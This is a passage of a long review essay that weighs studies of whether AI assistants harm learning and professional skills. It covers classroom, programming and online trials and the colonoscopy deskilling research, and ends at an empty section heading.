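The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that make practice harder but improve later performance. Manu Kapur's work on "productive failure" suggests that students can learn more from a lesson if they have already tried the problem and failed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) builds on this research.

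Effort isn't always useful, though. A beginner who doesn't know how to start may learn nothing from an hour of trying but a lot from a worked example. Koedinger and Aleven use the term "assistance dilemma" for the question of how much help to give. We should therefore expect an assistant to harm learning when it does work the learner could have practised, and to improve it when the learner would otherwise have stayed stuck. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, likewise warns that students may not develop reasoning skills if they use AI to bypass the struggle of acquiring them.

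### Maths practice with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

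The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which gave the answer if asked. The rest had a guided tutor, also based on GPT-4, that was instructed to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers had supplied this tutor with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

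| Average score out of 100 | No AI | Plain chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam without help | 32 | 27 | 32 |

Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the no-AI group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. The exam difference was about 5 points out of 100, or 0.2 standard deviations, which is modest but came from only a few hours of practice with the chatbot. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no clear difference to exam scores, so practice scores were a poor guide to learning with either tool.

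The students didn't notice the difference. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports a survey at the end of each session that asked them how they had done. Students with the plain chatbot rated their learning and exam performance no lower than the no-AI group rated theirs. Those with the guided tutor rated their performance higher than the no-AI group did, though they had not done better. Knowledge at Wharton adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

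The plain-chatbot group understandably missed a 5-point loss, since no student could know what they would have scored after a different kind of practice. The guided group's mistake is more informative, because they seem to have judged themselves partly by how well the practice had gone, even though they had just taken an exam without help.

The plain chatbot may have harmed learning by giving wrong answers or by doing the students' work. When the researchers repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But its reasoning mistakes on a practice problem did not clearly lower students' scores on the matching exam problem, and students mostly asked it for the answer. Bastani and colleagues therefore conclude that students relied on the chatbot to do their work.

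This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Their figures imply that a chatbot that never made mistakes would have lowered exam scores by about 3.5 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 2. The guided tutor also differed from the plain chatbot in both having the correct solutions and withholding them, so the trial can't show which difference protected the students.

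### Developers learning a new tool

In a trial for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) recruited 52 professional and freelance programmers. All of them used the programming language Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

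Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper puts the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap is large, at 0.74 standard deviations, though an estimate from 52 people is imprecise. It was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone.

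The AI group was not clearly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. They took about 23 minutes on average, and the group without AI took about 25. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

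| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
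| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the top three rows averaged 33%. People who had the assistant write the code could apparently still learn if they then made sure they understood it.

But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more curious programmers. Each row covers only two to seven people, so one unusual person could change its average a lot. The table is a useful source of ideas about how to use an assistant, but it doesn't show that a person who delegates everything would score 30 points more by asking different questions.

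Unlike the Turkish students, the developers with AI seem to have had some sense that they had learned less, since they rated their own learning lower than those without it did. Experienced programmers may be better judges of whether they have learned a library, or they may have found it obvious that they hadn't written the code.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues tested whether very brief help affects what people do next. In three online experiments, 1,222 adults in the United States answered practice questions with or without GPT-5, then three more questions without it. The first two experiments used fractions and the third used reading comprehension. The assistant already had each question, and in the fraction experiments it also had the solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. People could skip questions.

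| Unaided test | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Right answers after AI help | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Right answers without earlier help | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Difference in standard deviations | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Questions skipped after AI help | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Questions skipped without earlier help | 11% | 7% | 1% |
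| Difference in standard deviations | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

In all three experiments, people who had used AI got fewer answers right. The difference in skipping could be due to chance in the second experiment, but not in the other two.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, which removed 43 people from the group without AI but only 6 from the AI group. People who could barely do fractions could pass this check by copying the assistant's answers. The second experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone a test without AI first, and it is also the largest. Its result, a loss of 6 percentage points, is therefore the best estimate for fractions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports the effect from the reading experiment alone, −0.42, as the effect across all the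 trials.

The assistant had the correct solutions to the fractions problems, so at least those results do not depend on it making mistakes. This makes the results stronger evidence than the Turkish trial that a more accurate assistant can still leave people less able to work alone.

It is less clear that anyone lost a skill. Among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, the share of right answers fell by 11 percentage points between the first test and the last. But the first test had only one-step problems such as 3/5 + 1/4, while two of the three problems in the last test had more steps. The group without AI did about as well on the harder problems as on the easy ones, presumably because they had practised in between. One of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem. The simplest explanation is that people who asked for answers got less practice.

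Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence. But everyone received the same pay regardless of their score, so people had little reason to work hard once the assistant was gone. Some may also have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing it without warning. Skipped questions counted as wrong, and in each experiment the increase in skipping was about half the size of the drop in correct answers. Even if people would have solved every question they skipped, the extra skipping would explain only about half of that drop.

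The researchers suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slow. They also think that people who rarely work alone "never learn what they are capable of", so they give up on problems they could have solved. That would be a failure of metacognition, but the experiments can't test this explanation because they did not ask people how confident they were. People took the test right after losing the assistant, so it is unclear whether the effect fades within hours or builds up over months.

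Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that assistants lower engagement. In one course, offering students GPT-4 reduced the share who took an optional diagnostic exam by 4.3 percentage points. However, the experiment on fractions and metacognitive feedback in *Designing Against Deskilling* found no significant average harm from access to an assistant.

### Learning more with an assistant

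In a trial at Harvard, students learned more physics in less time with an AI tutor than in a good active-learning class (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*). The trial involved 194 undergraduates over two weeks in autumn 2023. Each student learned about one topic, surface tension or fluid flow, in class and the other at home with a tutor the researchers had built. The researchers measured learning with tests before and after each lesson.

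The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together instead of listening to a lecture, with feedback from experienced instructors and explanations after they had tried. The tutor used the same activities, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes written for the class. According to KQED, the tutor had instructions to encourage students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. It also took them through each solution one step at a time.

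This is consistent with the Turkish trial, where students who had used the guided tutor did much better in the exam than those who had used the plain chatbot. Kestin and colleagues did not test a plain chatbot, and KQED reports that they too think unguided use of ChatGPT lets students finish assignments without thinking critically. They compared their tutor with a class, where everyone moves at roughly the same speed, so some of the benefit may have come from letting students work at their own pace, which a good textbook also does.

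The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the researchers recommend using such a tutor to introduce difficult material, which would free class time for advanced problem-solving. The study covered two lessons, so it can't show whether students would learn as much from a whole course taught this way.

People can also learn more with an ordinary assistant. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 students study a topic and write about it, some with AI and some without. The students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken afterwards without it. Studying without AI had raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so AI added about a quarter to what students learned in one session. A smaller gain remained a week later.

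Cheating may account for part of this result. Students who had used AI while studying were more likely to cheat in the first test. When the researchers excluded everyone who admitted cheating, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations.

The students knew more but didn't feel that they did. In the Turkish trial, students with the guided tutor wrongly felt that they had done better. Neither group's impression was a good guide to whether the assistant had helped them learn.

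Complete answers can teach people too. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on maths problems with worked solutions written by ChatGPT, with help written by human tutors, or with no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's solutions and under 2% with no help. Unlike the students in Turkey, the people with no help had no textbook, so this is an easier comparison for the AI.

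### Customer-service agents during outages

Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, contrasts the Turkish trial with a *Quarterly Journal of Economics* study of 5,172 customer-support agents. An assistant suggested replies for the agents to use in text chats with customers. With the assistant, they resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

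The assistant sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours, so the researchers could see how agents did without it. During outages one month after agents started using the assistant, their chats took about as long as before they had it, but by three months, their chats during outages were shorter. The agents seem to have learned something over time that they could use on their own.

Agents who had followed the suggestions most closely in their first month became faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not improve. The developers, in contrast, learned least when they left the work to the assistant. The results differ because a suggested reply is an example of the skill itself, which is writing to customers. An agent who sends it sees how a good reply is worded and how the customer reacts, and can use the same wording the next day. Someone who copies "11/20" as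 the answer to a fraction problem doesn't see how to solve it, so they learn nothing about fractions.

Tsipursky proposes a similar explanation, that agents get feedback on each suggestion while a student who copies a solution skips the practice. He calls this a hypothesis because no single experiment has varied these conditions. Agents also used only 38% of the suggestions on average, so they regularly decided whether a reply was good enough to send.

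The evidence from outages is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages than before agents had the assistant, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. Agents are unlikely to be faster without its help, so the chats during outages were probably different, perhaps because customers had easier problems. The researchers also could not tell whether agents solved customers' problems equally well during outages.

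Other workers have not kept their gains after they stopped using AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which people wrote better posts and emails with AI, but their writing was no better afterwards without it. In another, consultants without technical training could do data analysis with AI but not once it was taken away. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. These people didn't learn from the assistant, but the studies don't show that it left them worse than before.

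### Programming courses

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students, published between 2023 and 2025, with 1,069 participants in total. It found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on exam scores. The average effect was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47.

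That average combines two kinds of exam. In three of the studies, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and their assisted performance was much better, by 0.76 standard deviations. In the other seven, nobody could use AI in the exam, and the effect was −0.06 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.36 to 0.24.

Maier and colleagues suggest that students may be using AI to complete tasks without taking in the reasoning. But the average effect of −0.06 shows only a lack of clear benefit, not harm. The range also includes a loss larger than the one in the Turkish trial, so the analysis doesn't show that AI is harmless. The individual results differed far more than chance would explain, so the average may combine courses in which AI helped with courses in which it did harm. Six of the ten studies also did not properly randomise students.

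### Why the results differ

The table lists the main results for unaided performance. Positive numbers mean that people who had used AI did better than the comparison group.

| Learners | Help they had | Time of the test | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths students | Plain chatbot | Same session | −0.19 |
| School maths students | Tutor that withheld answers | Same session | −0.01 |
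| Developers | Assistant that could write all the code | Same session | −0.74 |
| Adults doing fractions, second experiment | Assistant with the solution ready | Minutes later | −0.20 |
| Adults doing reading comprehension | Assistant that would give the answer | Minutes later | −0.42 |
| University students learning a topic | Ordinary assistant | Same session | +0.27 |

The most obvious explanation for the losses is that people get answers from the assistant instead of working them out. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they got 65% of the final problems right. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification got 76% right, about the same as the group without AI, which got 77%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a similar pattern among Contractor and Reyes's students. Those who asked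 the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

These comparisons exaggerate the effect of asking for answers, because they also reflect who asks. In the fractions experiment, another 12% of the AI group said they had not used the assistant at all, and they got 89% right. That was 12 points better than the group without AI, even though both had practised alone. These non-users must have been more able or more motivated, although the short first test had not shown it. If so, the people who asked for answers were probably weaker than average and would have done somewhat worse even without AI.

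A field experiment at a university provides better evidence, because the researchers influenced how students used an assistant. Students encouraged to use a course assistant used it more but did no better on their midterms. Guidance on how to use it for learning led to more tutor-like conversations, raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and made students 12 percentage points more likely to pass. So how people use an assistant seems to affect what they learn, though by less than the comparisons between self-selected groups suggest.

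It also matters whether the assistant takes over the work the test will require. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking for information. The test was about the topic, so the AI had done work that was incidental to what they were learning. In the Turkish trial, students asked the chatbot to solve the kinds of problem they would have to solve in the exam.

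Prior skill matters less than one might expect. Developers scored lower with AI at every level of programming experience, and Bastani and colleagues found little sign that the chatbot affected some kinds of student more than others. But all of the developers were new to Trio, so their years of experience may be a poor measure of what they knew about the quiz subject. New customer-service agents did gain more than experienced ones, which fits the expectation that novices gain more from worked solutions because they have less knowledge to practise with.

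The length of follow-up could matter a lot, but few studies have tested it. Most of the reported losses come from tests taken within an hour of using the assistant. These tests might understate the harm, since the benefits of effort often appear only later. They might also overstate it, if people soon recover from the irritation of losing the assistant. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI remembered less of it later, but students in Contractor and Reyes's study kept some of their gains for a week.

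Using an assistant for longer does not clearly change the result. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between short and long interventions, or between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper suggests that teaching tasks rarely needed GPT-4's extra abilities. But students can now hand over almost all the work in a school or university course to an assistant, whereas with GPT-3.5 they still had to do the hardest problems alone.

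### Tutors that withhold answers

If students learn less because they leave finding the answer to the assistant, it could refuse to give answers, or give them only after the student has tried. The Turkish and Harvard tutors both worked this way. In 2025 OpenAI added a similar study mode to ChatGPT, and Anthropic and Google added learning modes to Claude and Gemini. These modes use questions and hints to lead students towards the answer.

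In the Turkish trial, instructing the guided tutor to withhold answers changed how students worked. They sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with the tutor than other students spent with the plain chatbot. Over the four sessions, they also learned to ask for help and offer their own attempts. But in every session, about half or more of their conversations still included a request for the answer or a bare repetition of the question.

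Outside a trial, students can switch off a study mode or open an ordinary chat, and those with homework due soon have good reason to do so. In one experiment, students rated a guided chatbot as more useful and better for learning than a plain one, yet they used the plain one 12.9% more. They apparently knew which was better for them and still chose the quicker one, so telling students that guided tutors work better may not be enough to get them to use one. FutureEd reports Anthropic's finding that many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

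There is less evidence that withholding answers puts people off learning. In the meal-planning experiment described earlier, participants found the assistant more complex to use when its design forced them to think, and they seemed to like those designs slightly less. But the Harvard students were more engaged with their tutor than in class, perhaps because the tutor offered useful help at every step, while the meal-planning designs mainly delayed an answer people expected.

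Liu, Christian and colleagues doubt that tutors of this kind can solve the problem, because users will still be tempted to ask for answers. They want companies to train assistants to take account of what users will be able to do without them. But a request often doesn't show whether the user wants to learn. The chemist and the student of Japanese, for example, ask for the same translation.

Schools can control access more easily than companies can. In Turkey, a teacher and a member of the research staff watched each class to make sure students opened nothing else on their laptops. The exam results for the guided tutor therefore come from students who could not switch to a plain chatbot, and may not hold for students who use a study mode at home.

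## Whether trained people lose skills they already had

People who learned their job before they had an AI assistant may get worse at it after they start leaving part of the work to one. The best-known evidence comes from Polish doctors. After they started using AI to look for growths in the bowel, they found fewer growths than before on days when they worked without it. A larger Norwegian trial found no clear decline after doctors stopped using AI, and it is doubtful that the Polish doctors had lost any skill.

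### What would show a loss of skill

To show that AI use causes deskilling, researchers need to measure people's skill first, let them use AI for a while, and then test them without it. They also need a comparison group of similar people who did not use AI during the same period.

Unless researchers test people's skills before they start using AI, they can't tell people who lost a skill from people who never had it, such as an accountant who joined a firm after it automated its tax calculations. Without a comparison group that doesn't use AI, researchers may also blame AI for the effects of another change, such as a change in the patients a doctor sees.

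Skills also fade when no AI is involved. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* describes beginners who learned to stitch under a microscope and took the same test a year later. They had kept about 76% of the speed they had gained in training and 68% of their reduction in errors. Anyone who hands a task to an assistant and stops doing it will probably lose skill in the same way. Researchers should therefore compare people who delegate a task to AI with people who kept doing it, to measure the skill lost by delegating, and with people who simply stopped, to see whether AI does any extra harm.

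A lower score can also mean that people have learned an AI system's mistakes, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "mis-skilling".

People may also do worse without the AI because they are trying less hard. A doctor who is used to a system that marks suspicious spots may look less carefully when it is off, even though they could still find as many as ever if they concentrated. This could harm patients as much as a lost skill would, but a reminder might fix it, whereas a lost skill needs retraining. Researchers could distinguish lost skill from reduced effort by rewarding good unaided performance, recording how long people look and where, or testing them several times after taking the AI away. If people recover within days without being taught, they probably still had the skill.

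### The Polish endoscopists

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

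At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did about half of their colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after its arrival, when the doctors were still getting used to it.

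The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

This study measured doctors' performance on real patients before and after they used AI, with an outcome linked to cancer prevention. But it had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so anything else that changed between the autumn and the winter could have caused the decline.

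### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. That is possible, but the extra patients took the place of screening patients, so the total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies.

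A change in the patients seems at least as likely an explanation. Those in the second period were slightly younger (a median of 59 instead of 62), which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They also did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. If people from the waiting lists had less serious reasons for coming, they may have had fewer adenomas to find.

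The results with AI switched on also suggest that something besides unaided skill had changed. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these 734 colonoscopies, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. With similar patients and equally careful doctors, a gain of that size would have brought the rate to about 36%. Either this system helped much less than usual, the patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were searching less carefully even with AI on.

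A few doctors account for much of the fall. The rate for the five women dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. Rates also fell the most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start. Regression to the mean would produce both patterns if these doctors and clinics had had an unusually good few months. But it doesn't explain the overall fall, since the researchers had not chosen the clinics for their high rates.

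Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. In the three months after the AI arrived, the doctors did 648 of these colonoscopies without it, not many fewer than the 795 they had done before. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill so quickly, and suggests that they may have changed their habits.

Budzyń and colleagues also explain their result by habit. They think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms missed more when they expected AI support. They had no record of how long the doctors in their own study spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't tell whether those doctors had started to hurry.

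Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the results more favourably in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study. They suggest that doctors who leave the spotting to AI may pay more attention to other things, such as making sure they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it safe as long as doctors keep the skills they need when the AI is off or wrong. The study did not measure these other parts of the examination. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are so rare that the study could have missed a moderate change.

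In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

If AI use did cause the fall, trials that compare doctors' work with and without AI could exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors may have become less careful when working without it. In Poland, detection was about 3 percentage points higher with AI than without it during the same three months, but no higher than before the doctors started using AI.

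### Norwegian doctors after AI was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics from 2021 to 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven were less experienced. The researchers analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

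| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group changed clearly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved from 31.9% to 36.3%, but three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so the average mostly reflects the other four. The odds ratio, which accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy, is close to 1. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

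The result for the experienced doctors is less reassuring than it looks, because the AI had not helped them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, and doctors who paid little attention to the AI would have no reason to get worse without it.

The less experienced doctors did find more with AI, so they are a better test, and they showed no clear loss afterwards. But their colonoscopies in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. They may have improved with ordinary practice in that time, which could have hidden a small loss. The trial had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout.

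### Comparing the colonoscopy studies

The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian researchers counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, as estimated by the doctor. This difference could matter because AI mainly helps doctors find small adenomas. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by helping doctors find more adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. A doctor who had come to rely on AI to find adenomas under 5 millimetres could miss more of them without any change in the Norwegian figures.

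However, missing tiny adenomas may do little harm. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, question whether finding more of them prevents cancer. They think that the adenoma detection rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel, and that it may predict cancer less well when AI adds tiny growths to the count.

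The two results are also closer than "a fall" and "no change" suggest. Based on the odds ratios, the largest plausible fall for the experienced Norwegian doctors is from 28.3% to about 23%, and the smallest plausible fall for the Polish doctors is from 28.4% to about 26%. A real fall of three or four points would be consistent with both studies.

The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after people stop using AI. If doctors do recover without retraining, they had probably become less attentive rather than less skilled.

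Switching between working with and without AI may not always erode doctors' skills. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, their detection rate without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates seem to have improved. The study had no comparison centre without AI, so these doctors might have improved anyway.

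*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls it reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. All 19 doctors in the Polish study were experienced. Okumura and his colleagues are more cautious in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), writing that studies of deskilling have differed too much in length, participants and methods to allow definitive conclusions.

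### Accountants, pilots and drivers

The doctors in these studies kept doing colonoscopies. People who leave a whole task to a machine for years should be more likely to forget how to do it, and research on older kinds of automation includes such a case.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT company that had used specialised accounting software for more than a decade to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, and calculate how much value they lost each year. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that did not do this automatically. The accountants then had to do the calculations themselves, usually in a spreadsheet, and found they had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn the procedures.

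The researchers had no measure of what the accountants could do before they had the software. They relied on 18 interviews, and of the 13 in the first round, only two were with employees who worked directly on fixed assets. Some of the difficulty may have come from learning the new system or having more work. The interviews are good evidence that people struggled when they had to take the task back, but they don't show how much people had forgotten.

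The loss was also narrower than some accounts suggest. Aalto University says the firm's employees could no longer perform core accounting tasks. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), the paper it summarises, says they could not perform one specific accounting process without the software.

This evidence applies best to people who have an assistant do an entire task for years and never look at how it is done, and less to people who rewrite half of an assistant's first draft. Even with older office software, the results vary. The 2018 paper cites one study in which workers did not lose skills and another in which they knew less about the task but more about the system.

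Airline pilots are a common example of skill loss. The 2023 paper cites research that links crashes to pilots who could not respond properly when automatic systems failed. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori also cite research as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

A crash alone is weak evidence of deskilling, because it doesn't show that the same pilot would once have coped. A sudden failure in mid-flight may confuse even someone who flies by hand every day. Manual flying also depends on quick, coordinated movements, so it may fade at a different rate from the ability to draft a contract. But lawyers could end up in a similar position if an assistant handles all their routine contracts and they step in only when something goes wrong, because they would have little recent practice when they faced the hardest cases.

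Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) and Lenharo (2026), in the *Nature* article *Is AI ruining our skills?*, mention the claim that people who follow satellite navigation become worse at finding their way. Neither source describes an experiment that measured the same people before and after they started using satellite navigation. Comparing heavy and light users would not settle the question, because people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use it.

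A driver who follows satellite navigation through a new city may not learn its streets, but that is different from losing the ability to read a map. Similarly, someone who always asks an AI assistant for complete answers may know less about the subject but still be able to work things out when they have to.

### Particular skills and basic abilities

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills that people learn, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic cognitive abilities that they use in many tasks, such as selective attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). They expect people to lose skills that they hand over to AI completely, but think that basic abilities may be more resilient.

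They argue that people need practice to keep their skills, and that people who leave a task to AI don't get that practice. This is convincing for someone who stops doing the task. But their example of a lost skill is the Polish study, in which the doctors went on doing colonoscopies without AI. If those doctors did get worse, it was probably for some reason other than lack of practice.

Cash and colleagues draw on cognitive training research, in which people who practise a memory exercise get better at that exercise but not much better at other tasks. They take this as a sign that basic abilities are hard to change, and therefore that using AI is less likely to erode them.

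Attention and memory could be easy to damage even if they are hard to improve. Most people can't train themselves to see more sharply, for example, but their eyesight can get worse. A stronger reason for optimism is that people can't hand over all their use of attention and memory to an assistant. Someone who asks one for a recipe still has to remember what is in the oven.

Cash and colleagues also note that schooling is an exception, since it seems to raise basic abilities modestly. If the mental work of school is the reason, children who leave most of that work to AI might miss some of the benefit. The researchers say the effects of using AI for many years, or from early childhood, are open questions.

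They also ask how using AI affects people's metacognitive skills, but leave the question open. If judging one's own work is partly a learned skill, people who always let an assistant check their work could get worse at it, just as they could get worse at arithmetic. If it is more like a basic ability, it should decline less. None of the studies of doctors or accountants tested this.

### Why people may not notice

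People who lose a skill while using an assistant may not notice, because their finished work is as good as before. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this latent deskilling. At the Finnish company, it became apparent only after the old software was gone.

A 2023 paper describes how skill loss from automation can reinforce itself. As people rely more on automation, they become complacent. They pay less attention to what the system is doing, do less to maintain their knowledge and check the results less carefully. As a result, they understand the task less well and have more reason to rely on the system. One accountant said that with automation, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". The paper also warns that both workers and managers may not notice the loss.

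Even people who regularly work without AI can find a decline hard to see. The Polish doctors did an average of 42 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months before they started using AI. At the old detection rate, a doctor would find adenomas in about 12 of them, and at the new rate in about 9. The number could easily vary that much by chance from one three-month period to the next. And when a doctor misses an adenoma, usually nobody tells them, so the colonoscopy looks the same to them as one with no adenoma.

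None of the three colonoscopy studies reports asking the doctors how well they thought they were doing without AI, so we don't know whether they misjudged themselves. Cash and colleagues raise the possibility that people come to remember an AI's ideas as their own. Those people would then credit themselves with knowledge they don't have.

Lenharo reports a 2026 survey in the United States in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried that over-reliance on AI would lead to a loss of skills. The survey shows how common the worry is, not how many people have lost a skill. Someone can worry about deskilling in their profession without noticing it in themselves, or worry about a loss that never happens.

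To find out whether they have lost a skill, people need a record of how they perform without help. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and regularly schedule work or simulation with the AI off. One doctor's figures would take a long time to become reliable, as the 42 colonoscopies show, but a hospital could combine its doctors' results and spot a decline much sooner.

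## Assistants designed to support users' metacognition

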